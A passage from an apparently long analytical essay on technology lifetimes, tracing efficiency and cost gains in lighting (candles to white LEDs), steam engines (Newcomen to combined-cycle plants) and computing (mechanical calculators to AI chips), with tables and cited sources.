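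Bright blue LEDs therefore came 31 years after red ones. Whether those years count as part of the LED's history depends on where the paradigm starts. *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities*, a report for the US Department of Energy (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), describes LED lighting as a technology of the last two decades, although its working principle was 60 years old by then. In 2011, 49 years after Holonyak's demonstration, Philips won the department's prize for an LED replacement for the 60-watt bulb.

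Once white LEDs existed, they improved quickly. The efficacy of cool-white LED packages (the chip with its phosphor and casing) rose from about 25 lumens per watt around 2002 to more than 160 around 2017. This rate, about 0.12 a year, is three times the filament's rate in its best decades.

People often describe LED progress by Haitz's law, which the physicist Roland Haitz proposed around 2000. It states that the cost per lumen falls tenfold each decade while the light from one package rises twentyfold. These are exponential rates of −0.23 and 0.30 a year. Neither rate measures efficacy, and a package can give more light by using more power.

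In 2021 Samsung announced an LED package that produced 235 lumens per watt, the highest in the industry at the time. Its predecessor had also been the industry's highest, at 220, according to LEDinside's *Samsung Achieves 220 Lumens per Watt with New Mid-Power LED Package*. At the end of 2025, LED professional's *Bridgelux Expands into High-Power Outdoor Lighting with New High-Efficacy LED Platforms* (2025) listed new high-power packages at 200 to 230. The IEA's figure for the best products available in 2026 is 230.

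LEDs that use phosphors have little room left to become more efficient. The US Department of Energy's *2019 Lighting R&D* (2020) put their practical limit at 255 lumens per watt, and Samsung's package reaches 92% of that. Tsao and colleagues cite a limit of 408 lumens per watt for any source of white light that shows colours well, and the same package reaches 58% of that. Going far beyond 255 would mean mixing light from LEDs of several colours, which avoids the phosphor's losses, but green and yellow LEDs are much less efficient than blue and red ones.

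Inside Lighting (2022), summarising Pattison and colleagues, reported that the performance of LED packages was not about to plateau. Manufacturers' announcements since then suggest a plateau, at least for LEDs with phosphors. The announcements are weak evidence, because manufacturers choose their own test conditions and can test at low currents, where LEDs are more efficient.

Ordinary LED products are far less efficient than the record. The average LED on sale gives about 100 lumens per watt, double the 2015 figure, and could double again without exceeding the current record. Pattison and colleagues found that over about a decade the efficacy of the 90th-percentile household bulb rose only from 69 to 92 lumens per watt, while that of the 90th-percentile office ceiling panel rose from 72 to 131. One reason is that manufacturers can make a lamp more cheaply by using fewer LEDs and running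 each at a higher current, which lowers efficacy.

### The sequence as a whole

The table counts fuel energy for flames and mantles, and electrical energy for the other lamps. The tungsten, fluorescent and early LED efficacies are round figures for typical products.

| Light source | First demonstration | First sale | Fast-gain period | Lumens per watt at start and end | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
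| Tallow candle | Antiquity | Antiquity | None on record | 0.076 in both 1800 and 1830 | Argand oil lamp, 1780s |
| Oil lamp | Prehistory; Argand burner 1780 | Argand burner 1784 | 1780s to about 1840 | 0.06 to 0.13 | Gas flame, mid-1800s |
| Gas flame | 1792 | About 1812 | 1820s to about 1880 | 0.13 to 0.25 | Gas mantle, about 1891 |
| Kerosene lamp | 1853 | 1850s | 1850s to about 1880 | 0.05 to 0.16 | Behind the gas flame from the start |
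| Gas mantle | 1885 | 1887 | 1891 to 1916 | 0.59 to 0.87 | Tungsten filament, about 1920, counting power-station fuel |
| Carbon filament | 1879 | 1880 | 1880 to about 1900 | 2.6 to 3.7 | Tungsten filament, by 1907 |
| Tungsten filament | 1904 | By 1907 | 1907 to 1920 | About 8 to 11.8 | Fluorescent tube, 1938 |
| Fluorescent tube | 1934 | 1938 | 1938 to 1990s, unevenly | About 35 to 100 | White LED, about 2010 |
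| White LED | Red 1962, bright blue 1993 | 1996 | About 2002 to about 2021 | About 25 to 235 | Nothing yet |

The successor gaps vary. The filament's fast gains began before the mantle's ended, so that gap is negative. The gap was 18 years between the filament and the fluorescent tube, and perhaps five to ten between the tube and the white LED. Researchers had already been working on LEDs for about 40 years when white ones began to improve quickly. If they had started only when fluorescent tubes stalled, the gap would have been far longer.

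### How long each takeover took

Grubler and colleagues, citing the economic historian Roger Fouquet, report that 80% of American lighting, measured in lumen-hours, switched from kerosene and gas to electricity within 25 years. Earlier British changes, to whale-oil lamps and to town gas, took between 75 and 126 years. Grubler and colleagues attribute the rapid adoption of electric light to a rare combination of a valued new service and rapidly falling costs.

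The contrast is probably weaker than it looks, because these numbers come from different countries. Fouquet and Pearson describe Britain's change from candles to gas as rapid, lasting from the 1810s to about 1850. Electric light went on sale there in the 1880s and began to dominate in the 1920s. By that account, gas and electric light each took about 40 years to become the leading source of light. The longer figures for gas may be based on a stricter end point, since many households could not afford the pipes until companies introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s.

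Gas and kerosene lighting each took about ten years to go from invention to the start of market uptake, the shortest such period in Fouquet's British cases.

LEDs are still replacing older lighting. Pattison and colleagues estimate that LEDs made up 35% of installed American lighting in 2020 and forecast 84% for 2035. A symmetrical S-curve through those two points gives a turnover time of about 29 years, close to the 25 years for electric light. This turnover time is based on lighting units rather than lumen-hours, and it depends on the forecast. Adoption also varies widely by use. LEDs made up 66% of outdoor lighting in 2020 but only 33% of lighting in homes, where, as the IEA notes, people tend to wait until an old bulb fails.

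### If the metric is the price of light

A million lumen-hours is about the amount of light a 60-watt bulb produces in 1,400 hours. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that this much light cost £8,000 in Britain in 1800, £2,600 in 1850, £250 in 1900, £18 in 1950 and £2.50 in 2000, all at 2000 prices. The price fell by about 2% a year from 1800 to 1850, 5% a year from 1850 to 1950, and 4% a year from 1950 to 2000.

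Measured this way, the filament's long plateau disappears. The bulb hardly improved between 1950 and 1980, yet the price of light fell sevenfold between 1950 and 2000. Tsao and colleagues calculate the cost of light as

cost of light = (price of energy ÷ efficacy) × (1 + κ)

where κ, about one third, covers lamps and fittings. By their figures, the price of British electricity fell by a factor of about 2.5 over those 50 years. The rest came mostly from the spread of fluorescent and other discharge lamps, but its size is uncertain. Fouquet and Pearson had originally put the average efficacy of British lighting in 2000 at 25 lumens per watt. Tsao and colleagues replaced this with 54, because the lower figure seemed to give too much weight to filament bulbs.

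The date of a crossover also depends on what is measured. Electric light became cheaper than gas in Britain only in the 1920s, more than 40 years after the first filament lamps and close to the crossover date obtained by counting power-station fuel. White LEDs passed fluorescent tubes on efficacy around 2010, but early LED lamps were expensive, and the Department of Energy first described price as no longer a barrier for consumers in its 2020 report.

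Over centuries, efficacy still explains most of the fall in the price of light. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* attributes the decline since 1300 to a tenfold drop in the price of energy and a nearly 1,400-fold gain in efficiency. Any much larger fall from here would have to come from cheaper electricity or cheaper fittings, because an LED at 235 lumens per watt can improve by a factor of only 1.7 before it reaches the limit of 408. In Pattison and colleagues' cost breakdowns for 2019, the housing was already the largest expense in every type of LED lamp they examined.

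## Engines from Newcomen to the steam turbine

A steam engine burns fuel to boil water and uses the steam to do work, such as pumping out a mine or turning a generator. The usual performance metric is thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful work. It rose from about 0.6% for the mine pumps of the mid-1700s to about 41% for the best American power station of 1960, as engineers removed one large source of wasted heat after another. An analyst can treat this history as one long paradigm or several short ones, and the choice changes the average lifetime by a factor of six.

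### Duty, efficiency and the Carnot limit

Eighteenth-century engineers could not measure the energy in coal, so they rated engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine lifted one foot for each bushel of coal it burned.

Every 10 million of duty corresponds to an efficiency of about 1%. Lifting one pound by one foot takes 1.356 joules, so an engine with a duty of 100 million did about 136 megajoules of work per bushel of coal. A bushel of the Welsh coal used in Cornwall weighed about 94 pounds (43 kg) and held roughly 1,390 megajoules of heat, which gives an efficiency of 9.8%. A bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds, so the same duty corresponds to a slightly higher efficiency. The efficiencies in some histories are about 50% higher because they are based on poorer coal.

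In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that any engine driven by heat has a maximum efficiency, which depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern form,

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) ÷ T(hot)

with both temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 15°C (288 K), the limit is 23%. Raising the steam to 150°C lifts the limit to 32%. Engineers can therefore improve an engine by using hotter steam or by bringing it closer to the limit for the steam it already has. Few of them read Carnot at the time. Until about 1850 most thought of steam as something that pushed by its pressure, with heat needed only to produce it.

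### Newcomen, Smeaton and Watt

Thomas Savery's steam pump of 1698 pressed steam directly onto the water it was lifting, which wasted much of the steam because it condensed on contact. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 put a piston between the steam and the water being pumped. Steam filled a cylinder beneath the piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. A rocking beam passed the motion to the pump.

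For the next half century, builders mainly made these engines larger and cheaper, for example by replacing brass cylinders with iron ones. The engines' power rose, but their efficiency probably changed little. The engineer John Smeaton made the first good measurements in 1769, when he surveyed fifteen engines near Newcastle. According to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), their average duty was 5.59 million, an efficiency of about 0.6%.

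Smeaton then built a small engine at home and varied one part at a time until he found the best proportions for each. He also designed a better machine for boring cylinders, which reduced friction and heat loss. His engine of 1772 reached a duty of 9.45 million, an efficiency of about 1.1%. Most of the measured improvement in Newcomen's design came in three years, nearly sixty years after its introduction.

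Smeaton could not remove the design's largest source of waste. Each jet of water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal. Keeping the cylinder hot saved fuel but spoiled the vacuum. In 1765 James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot and the condenser cold. He patented the idea in 1769, and the first full-scale engines started work in 1776. Their duty was about 18 million at first and 26 million once the design had settled, or thermal efficiencies of roughly 1.8% and 2.5%.

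Reports of higher figures are doubtful. Pole found no records to support a claim that Watt's engines in Cornwall regularly reached 24 to 32 million. A survey made in Cornwall in 1798, during a lawsuit over Watt's patent, found an average of about 17 million, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry. The best engine reached 27 million, so far above the rest that people suspected a mistake.

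The comparison with older engines also overstated Watt's improvement. He and his partner Matthew Boulton charged customers according to the coal they saved, measured against a standard duty of 7.04 million. Pole notes that this standard left out Smeaton's improvements, which had raised duty by 40 or 50%. Watt's mature design was not quite three times as efficient as Smeaton's best engine.

Progress in steam engines paused during the 1790s for legal as well as technical reasons. Watt's patent ran until 1800, and the courts read it so broadly that it covered almost any alternative to Newcomen's design. Watt also opposed high-pressure steam, partly because he feared boiler explosions.

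### The Cornish engines

Cornwall's tin and copper mines flooded easily, and their owners had to bring coal by sea from Wales, so they had more reason than most to save fuel. But after Watt's patent expired, they let their engines deteriorate. In 1811 the three pumping engines at Dolcoath mine did only 13, 8 and 8 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal.

That year a group of mine managers appointed Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, to measure the engines and publish the results every month in *Lean's Engine Reporter*. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how the reports let engineers see which designs worked best. Rival engineers rarely patented their improvements. Cornwall accounted for 9% of British steam-engine patents before 1813 and for less than 1% between 1813 and 1852, when it led the field. Many investors held shares in several mines, so they gained when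 engines improved anywhere in the district.

The reporters calculated duty as

duty = (weight of water per stroke × length of pump stroke × number of strokes) ÷ bushels of coal

A locked mechanical counter recorded the strokes, and only the reporter held the key, so the engine's crew could not alter it. The coal figure came from the mine's accounts. The reporters calculated the weight of the water from the size of the pumps, which gave too high a figure whenever the pumps leaked or did not fill. Three sets of experiments in the 1830s found that this overstated the water by 4 to 13.5%. Errors in the stroke length and the counter added a few per cent more. These errors are small compared with a several-fold rise in duty, and Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, still treats the reports as a good source.

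The *Reporter*'s incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness. In 1834 it covered about half of the 105 pumping engines in a census of the county, and by 1864 it covered only 13% of 253. Large engines appeared in it far more often than small ones and were generally more efficient, so the published average was probably higher than the true one.

The main technical change was to use steam expansively. In Watt's ordinary engine, steam entered the cylinder for most of the stroke and left with much of its pressure unused. Richard Trevithick's engine of 1812 took in steam at higher pressure, and the valve could close after as little as a tenth of the stroke. The trapped steam then expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. In the mid-1820s Samuel Grose insulated the cylinders and pipes, and his best engine soon passed 80 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal.

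The average duty rose from 19.3 million in 1812 to above 50 million in the early 1840s. The duty of the best engine rose from 26.4 million in 1813 to about 100 million. This is an exponential growth rate of about 0.045 a year, close to the filament lamp's rate in its best decades. Progress came in three bursts, in the 1810s, around 1830 and around 1840. In a special trial in 1835, one engine reached 125 million, a thermal efficiency of about 12%.

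Hotter steam explains only a small part of this. The steam in the 1835 trial was at roughly 150°C, which raised the Carnot limit about 40% above that of Watt's engines, but the duty was about four times Watt's best. Most of the gain came from many small reductions in waste, and contemporaries could credit few of them to any one person.

Some engineers outside Cornwall refused to believe the figures. Nuvolari recounts that in 1838 G. H. Palmer used the heat theory of his day to calculate that no steam engine could exceed 44 million. Cornish engines had passed that figure more than ten years earlier. Palmer's mistake shows the risk of using a theoretical limit to judge how much further a technology can improve, since the theory may be wrong.

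Nuvolari dates the rapid gains to about 1811 to 1846, after which Cornish practice ran into diminishing returns while duty was still well below the physical limit. Average duty then fell. High-pressure steam hit the piston hard at the start of each stroke and broke pumps and rods, and one local newspaper argued that any coal saved above a duty of 70 million cost too much in repairs. The mines also got deeper, and more of the pumps ran along sloping shafts with greater friction. Copper output declined in the following decades, so the owners ordered fewer new engines on which to try new ideas.

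Most of the rest of Britain had not yet adopted the Cornish methods. Coal was cheap in Lancashire, and cotton mills needed smooth rotation, which the jerky Cornish cycle could not provide. Mill owners there mostly kept low-pressure engines until the 1840s. The fast gains from high-pressure steam would therefore appear a generation later in an efficiency record from Lancashire than in one from Cornwall.

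### Compound and triple-expansion engines

Steam cools as it expands, and cools the cylinder around it. The next charge of hot steam then condenses on the metal before it can do any work. A compound engine reduces this loss by expanding the steam in two cylinders in turn, and a triple-expansion engine in three, so that no cylinder goes through the full change of temperature.

Jonathan Hornblower patented a compound engine in 1781, but compounding saves much fuel only at pressures above about 60 pounds per square inch, several times what he used. Arthur Woolf tried again in Cornwall with higher pressures. In an 1825 test, his compound engine and a single-cylinder engine both did about 42 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal. Since the single-cylinder engine was cheaper to build and maintain, Woolf went back to it.

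Compounding succeeded in the mills because two cylinders gave a smoother motion. In 1841 the Lancashire manufacturer Benjamin Hick listed a compound engine that burned 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (about 4% efficiency), against 14 pounds for his low-pressure engine (about 1.4%). From 1845 many owners added a high-pressure cylinder to an engine they already had. Triple-expansion engines spread in the 1880s, first in ships, and by 1900 the best large engines burned about 1.2 pounds per horsepower-hour (roughly 16% efficiency).

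Compound engines improved throughout these decades, but they started far behind the best Cornish pumps and may not have overtaken them until the 1870s or 1880s. The best efficiency of any engine therefore levelled off for perhaps 30 or 40 years from the 1840s, while ordinary engines got much better.

### The turbine

In 1884 the engineer Charles Parsons built a steam engine without a piston. In his turbine, steam flows continuously past rows of blades and turns a shaft. Each part stays at a nearly constant temperature, which removes the loss that compound engines could only reduce. A turbine can also extract work from steam at very low pressure, for which a piston engine would need an impractically large cylinder. If the steam's pressure dropped across a single row of blades, the steam would move so fast that the blades would have to spin at a dangerous speed. Parsons therefore divided the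 pressure drop among many rows.

Parsons's first turbine, built in 1884, produced 7.5 kilowatts at an efficiency of about 1.6%, far below the piston engines of the time. Turbines caught up with the best piston engines in the early 1900s, and a 25-megawatt turbine built for Chicago in 1912 reached about 25%. Efficiency therefore grew at an exponential rate of about 0.1 a year over 28 years, the fastest in this history. Part of the gain came from size alone, since steam leaking around the blades matters less in a large turbine.

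Later improvements dealt mostly with heat lost to the cooling water. Engineers began to draw off some of the partly expanded steam to warm the water going into the boiler. They also sent steam back to the boiler for reheating halfway through its expansion. Steam temperatures rose from roughly 300°C before the First World War to about 540°C in the 1950s. The average efficiency of American power stations rose from about 9% in 1920 to 24% in 1950 and 32% in 1960.

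### The plateau in American power stations

AI Impacts, using Sahal's data for 1920 to 1970, finds that the average efficiency of steam plants stopped rising three times. The first two plateaus began in 1933 and 1943 and lasted five years each. They fell in the Depression and around the Second World War, when utilities built few new plants. The third began in 1960 and continued to the end of the data in 1970. Gordon's *Forward into the Past* (1992), which covers almost all American fossil-fuelled plants from 1948 to 1987, finds that fuel efficiency advanced rapidly until the late 1960s.

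The two dates are compatible because the national average rose slowly between them, from about 32% in 1960 to just under 33% in 1965. An observer can therefore place the end of fast gains on either side of those years. The average then hardly changed for decades. CleanTechnica (2008) put it at 33%, the same as in 1980.

The immediate obstacle was that the ordinary steels used in boilers and turbines slowly stretch under load above about 565°C. The Eddystone station near Philadelphia, which opened in 1960, used special alloys to run its steam at 649°C and reached about 41% efficiency. The alloys were expensive, and because they expand more than ordinary steels when heated, thick parts tended to crack as the plant's output changed. The operators later reduced the steam temperature to about 610°C.

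Most utilities then went back to about 540°C because coal was cheap in the 1960s, and the fuel saved at higher temperatures did not pay for the alloys and the extra breakdowns. Going from 540°C to 650°C raises the Carnot limit only from about 63% to 67%, and a real plant gains less. From the 1970s, pollution controls and cooling towers also used some of each plant's output. The historian Richard Hirsh adds that most managers did not recognise the stall, or did not want to believe in it, after decades of steady improvement.

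Better steels later raised the limit. A Danish coal plant that opened in 1998 reached an efficiency of about 47% by the European measure, which leaves out the heat carried off by water vapour in the exhaust. By the American measure, which includes that heat, it reached about 45%, four percentage points more than Eddystone 38 years earlier.

### Gas and steam together

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and expands the hot gas directly through its blades. Modern ones run at around 1,500°C, much hotter than any steam plant, but their exhaust is still at about 600°C. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. If the gas turbine converts 43% of the fuel's energy and the steam turbine converts 37% of what is left, the total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.37, or 64%.

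One of the first combined plants, at Korneuburg in Austria, opened in 1961 with an efficiency of about 33%. Combined plants became more efficient than the best steam-only plants in the 1980s, and the best now reach about 64% (58% by the American method of calculation). Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* cites figures from the Japanese utility TEPCO as signs that thermal efficiency stopped stagnating after the 1990s.

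Combined-cycle plants began improving just as American steam plants stalled, so the successor gap was close to zero. But the best available efficiency barely rose for about 25 years, because combined-cycle plants first had to catch up with steam plants.

### One paradigm or several

The efficiencies below are for good machines of each period. They are based on the work done lifting water for pumping engines, the work done in the cylinders for compound engines, and mostly the electricity produced for turbines.

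| Design | Main loss it reduced | First built | Fast-gain period | Efficiency at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engine, with Smeaton's improvements | Steam condensing on the pumped water; later, friction and heat loss | 1712 | 1712 to 1772, mostly after 1769 | About 0.6% to 1.1% |
| Watt engine | Reheating the cylinder at every stroke | 1776 | 1776 to about 1792 | 1.8% to 2.5% |
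| Cornish engine | Pressure left in the used steam | 1812 | 1811 to 1846 | 2.6% to 10% |
| Compound and triple-expansion engines | Steam condensing on cooled cylinder walls | 1780s | 1845 to about 1900 | 4% to 16% |
| Parsons turbine | The rest of that condensation, and unused low-pressure steam | 1884 | 1884 to 1912 | 1.6% to 25% |
| Large power-station turbine | Heat lost to cooling water | 1910s | 1912 to 1960 | 25% to 41% |
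| Combined cycle | Heat in a gas turbine's exhaust | About 1960 | 1961 onwards | 33% to 64% |

Leaving out the combined cycle, whose run is still censored, the same dates give four different average lifetimes.

| How the record is divided | Fast-gain periods in years | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All steam power together | 248 | 248 |
| Piston engines and turbines | 188, 76 | 132 |
| Four piston designs and one turbine | 60, 16, 35, 55, 76 | 48 |
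| Four piston designs, early turbines and large turbines | 60, 16, 35, 55, 28, 48 | 40 |

If the Newcomen engine's fast gains are limited to Smeaton's three years, the last average falls to 31.

Dividing these engines by working principle suggests two paradigms, the piston engine and the turbine. Watt's condenser and the compound engine's extra cylinder changed the parts of a piston engine, while the turbine replaced the piston altogether. A strict analyst might count three paradigms by separating piston engines driven by atmospheric pressure, such as Newcomen's, from those driven by steam pressure, such as Trevithick's.

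The longest lifetimes include long periods of little progress. The piston engine's 188 years include roughly half a century of little change before Smeaton and nearly two decades between Watt's last gains and the first Cornish ones. An engineer in 1800 would have been right to say that Watt's design would improve no further, but wrong to say the same of steam power, which had more than nine tenths of its improvement still to come. The shorter lifetimes are closer to what an engineer could have expected from the design of the time, but they are partly circular, because most of their boundaries fall where progress slowed or restarted.

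## Computing from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits

Calculating machines have used more working principles than lamps or engines, and most of the changes came between 1939 and 1971, when designers moved from gears to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally whole processors on a single chip. The usual performance metric is the cost per calculation. William Nordhaus estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that this cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after 1945.

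### How to compare a clerk with a microprocessor

Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in about 7 seconds and multiplies them in about 80. A million units of calculation would take that person 278 hours.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several tests into a chain. For machines built before about 1944, he mainly used the time they took to add, and assumed that those that couldn't multiply directly did so by repeated addition. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory and input and output time. For later machines he used benchmarks, standard sets of programs for tasks such as compressing files and playing chess.

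Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked it with a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec that works for any device:

computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The top line of Moravec's formula approximates the bits of information handled in each operation. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. A Dell computer took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications, which made it 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this formula. The chained tests gave 410 billion, a small difference on this scale.

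Nordhaus calculated each machine's cost by spreading its price over its working life and adding operating costs. He assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, a 10% real interest rate and 10% annual depreciation.

The early figures are much less certain. Nordhaus considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. He also thinks the index understates progress, because modern computers do many things that no adding machine could do.

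### From gears to chips

Mechanical calculators were rare for most of their history. In 1820 Thomas de Colmar patented the arithmometer, the first calculator to sell in any number, but only about 500 existed by 1865. Keyboard machines arrived in the 1880s, and by 1920 manufacturers had made about 910,000 calculators of all kinds. According to a 1909 report from the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk could add a column of figures six times as fast with one of its machines as by hand.

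After that, progress was slow. In 2006 prices, a million units of calculation cost $458 by hand, $146 with a typical machine of the late 1800s and $92 with a typical machine of 1900 to 1939. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds with an electric machine.

The table gives the years each technology appears in Nordhaus's data. He estimated rates of improvement for periods of about ten years rather than for each technology, so the rates correspond only approximately to the technologies.

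| Technology | What does the calculating | Years in the data | Yearly rate at which cost fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person with pencil and paper | Up to about 1900 | Baseline |
| Mechanical | Gears and levers | About 1623 to 1945 | 0.006 before 1945, not clearly different from zero |
| Electromechanical | Moving parts powered by electricity | 1902 to 1950 | As for mechanical |
| Relay | Metal switches moved by electromagnets | 1939 to 1944 | Too short to measure |
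| Vacuum tube | Currents controlled in a vacuum | 1942 to 1961 | 0.45 (1945–1955) |
| Separate transistors | Currents controlled in a semiconductor | 1956 to 1979 | 0.43 (1955–1965), 0.36 (1965–1975) |
| Microprocessor | Many transistors on one chip | 1971 to 2006, when the data end | 0.22 (1975–1985), 0.74 (1985–1995), 0.61 (1995–2006) |

A rate of 0.45 means the cost halved about every 18 months. A statistical test puts the start of this rapid fall in 1944, although the data are also consistent with neighbouring years. Relays lasted only five years in the data because a better switch, the vacuum tube, was already available. A relay has to move a piece of metal, which takes thousandths of a second, while a tube has no moving parts. Radio engineers had used tubes for decades before anyone built a computer with them.

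Each electronic technology appeared in computers several years before the previous one disappeared, and costs kept falling. The successor gaps were therefore around zero or negative. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later used this succession to argue that technological progress accelerates.

Computing costs fell more slowly between 1975 and 1985, early in the microprocessor's history, than in any other decade since the war, though still nearly twice as fast as white LEDs improved. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Part of it may come from a change in the machines he sampled. The typical computer of the 1980s had only half as much fast memory as that of the 1970s, which suggests that his sample had begun to include small personal computers as well as mainframes.

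### Why the integrated circuit has lasted so long

Vacuum tubes appear in Nordhaus's data for 19 years and separate transistors for 23. The microprocessor has been in use for 55 years so far, so its lifetime is a censored duration. Nordhaus does not separately list the simpler integrated circuits that computer makers adopted in the 1960s, before a whole processor fitted on one chip. By Sood and Tellis's rule, an integrated circuit might not be a new technology, since it still calculates with transistors. In that case the current paradigm began in 1956 and is 70 years old.

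An integrated circuit is unusually easy to improve because it consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, which manufacturers print onto silicon with light. Printing the parts smaller fits more of them on the same chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on chips made since 1959 and predicted that it would double every year until 1975. It did, and he then changed his prediction to a doubling every two years.

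Moore's law has held up well on that revised schedule. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one about every two years. But the H100 also has about 68 times the area, so transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. Chip companies came to treat the law as a schedule and needed ever more researchers to keep to it.

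For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of about two, while the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and run no hotter.

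Engineers call this Dennard scaling. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes it as a roadmap for the industry, which introduced a new generation of transistors about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and later every two years.

In practice, chip makers followed Dennard's rules loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, shows that chip makers kept the voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. They could do this because in the 1980s they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly while it is switching. The change cut a processor's power use about tenfold. CMOS had existed since 1963, but manufacturers did not need it for processors until the older circuits became too hot. Designers also roughly doubled clock speed, the number of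 steps a processor takes per second, with each generation, which was faster than the transistors were improving. Over about 20 years, the power used per unit of chip area rose thirtyfold.

### How Dennard scaling ended

Dennard scaling ended because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which it turns on. The size of this effect depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. Dennard had noted the problem in his original paper. According to the blog Shape of Code, chip makers struggled to go below about 1 volt, and current also leaked through the transistor's insulating layer once that layer was less than seven atoms thick.

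Estimates of the end date differ. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey puts it at about 2000 in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. Coyle and Hampton (2023) put it at around 2004 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, and Shape of Code puts it at 2007. One reason they differ is that voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor size a few years before clock speeds levelled off.

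Clock speed rose from about 5 million steps a second in the IBM PC of 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. It then levelled off at around 3.5 billion. Today, 20 years later, the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 billion in short bursts, less than twice that level.

Transistors kept shrinking after 2004 at almost the old pace. A Pentium 4 from that year, one of the last Intel processors designed mainly for clock speed, had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres. Transistor density doubled about every 2.6 years between the 4004 and this chip, and about every 2.8 years between this chip and the H100. The comparison is rough because it uses only three chips.

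Measured by clock speed, the integrated circuit's fast gains therefore ended in the early 2000s, after about 30 years of microprocessors, but measured by transistor count they were still continuing in 2022.

### Multicore and specialised chips

Designers could no longer make processors much faster, so they used the extra transistors to do more things at once. A circuit uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units at half speed can therefore do the same work as one at full speed while using less power. From the mid-2000s, ordinary computers came with two or more processors, called cores, on one chip.

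Extra cores speed up only the work that a program can divide among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast. Adding up a long ledger and adjusting every pixel in an image are easy to divide, but many other tasks are not.

Coyle and Hampton measured the consequences by extending Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in most computers, they used benchmarks that separately measure how fast a chip completes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. They also examined graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once. From around 2010, researchers increasingly used GPUs to train neural networks. The table shows yearly growth in performance per dollar.

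| Chip and kind of work | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, one whole-number task at a time | 29% | 15% | 6%, not clearly different from zero |
| CPU, many whole-number tasks at once | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| GPU | No data | 39% (from 2006) | 21% |

Coyle and Hampton report these rates as base-10 logarithms, so the 80% appears in their paper as 25.4%. Their CPU scores come mainly from servers. They chose 2005 and 2015 as break years in advance, so the slowdowns may have started somewhat earlier or later.

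Averaged over all the CPU tests, growth in performance per dollar fell from 57% a year before 2005 to 3% after 2015. The later figure is low in large part because of one test, single tasks with decimal numbers, where costs rose. Demand from AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up the prices of suitable chips. Without that test, growth after 2015 averages about 9% a year.

The trend for computing as a whole depends on the share of the work that GPUs do. Performance per dollar grew by about 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs did 5% of the work by 2022, and by 21% a year if they did half. Coyle and Hampton had no data on the true share, so they could not say which figure was closer.

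### AI chips to 2026

Most AI now runs on GPUs or on more specialised chips, such as Google's tensor processing units, which are built for the matrix multiplications that take up most of a neural network's time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49% as the current figure.

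Performance per dollar rose in steps, growing by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Someone who looked only at the first 18 months could have concluded that progress had plateaued, when the next product had not yet arrived.

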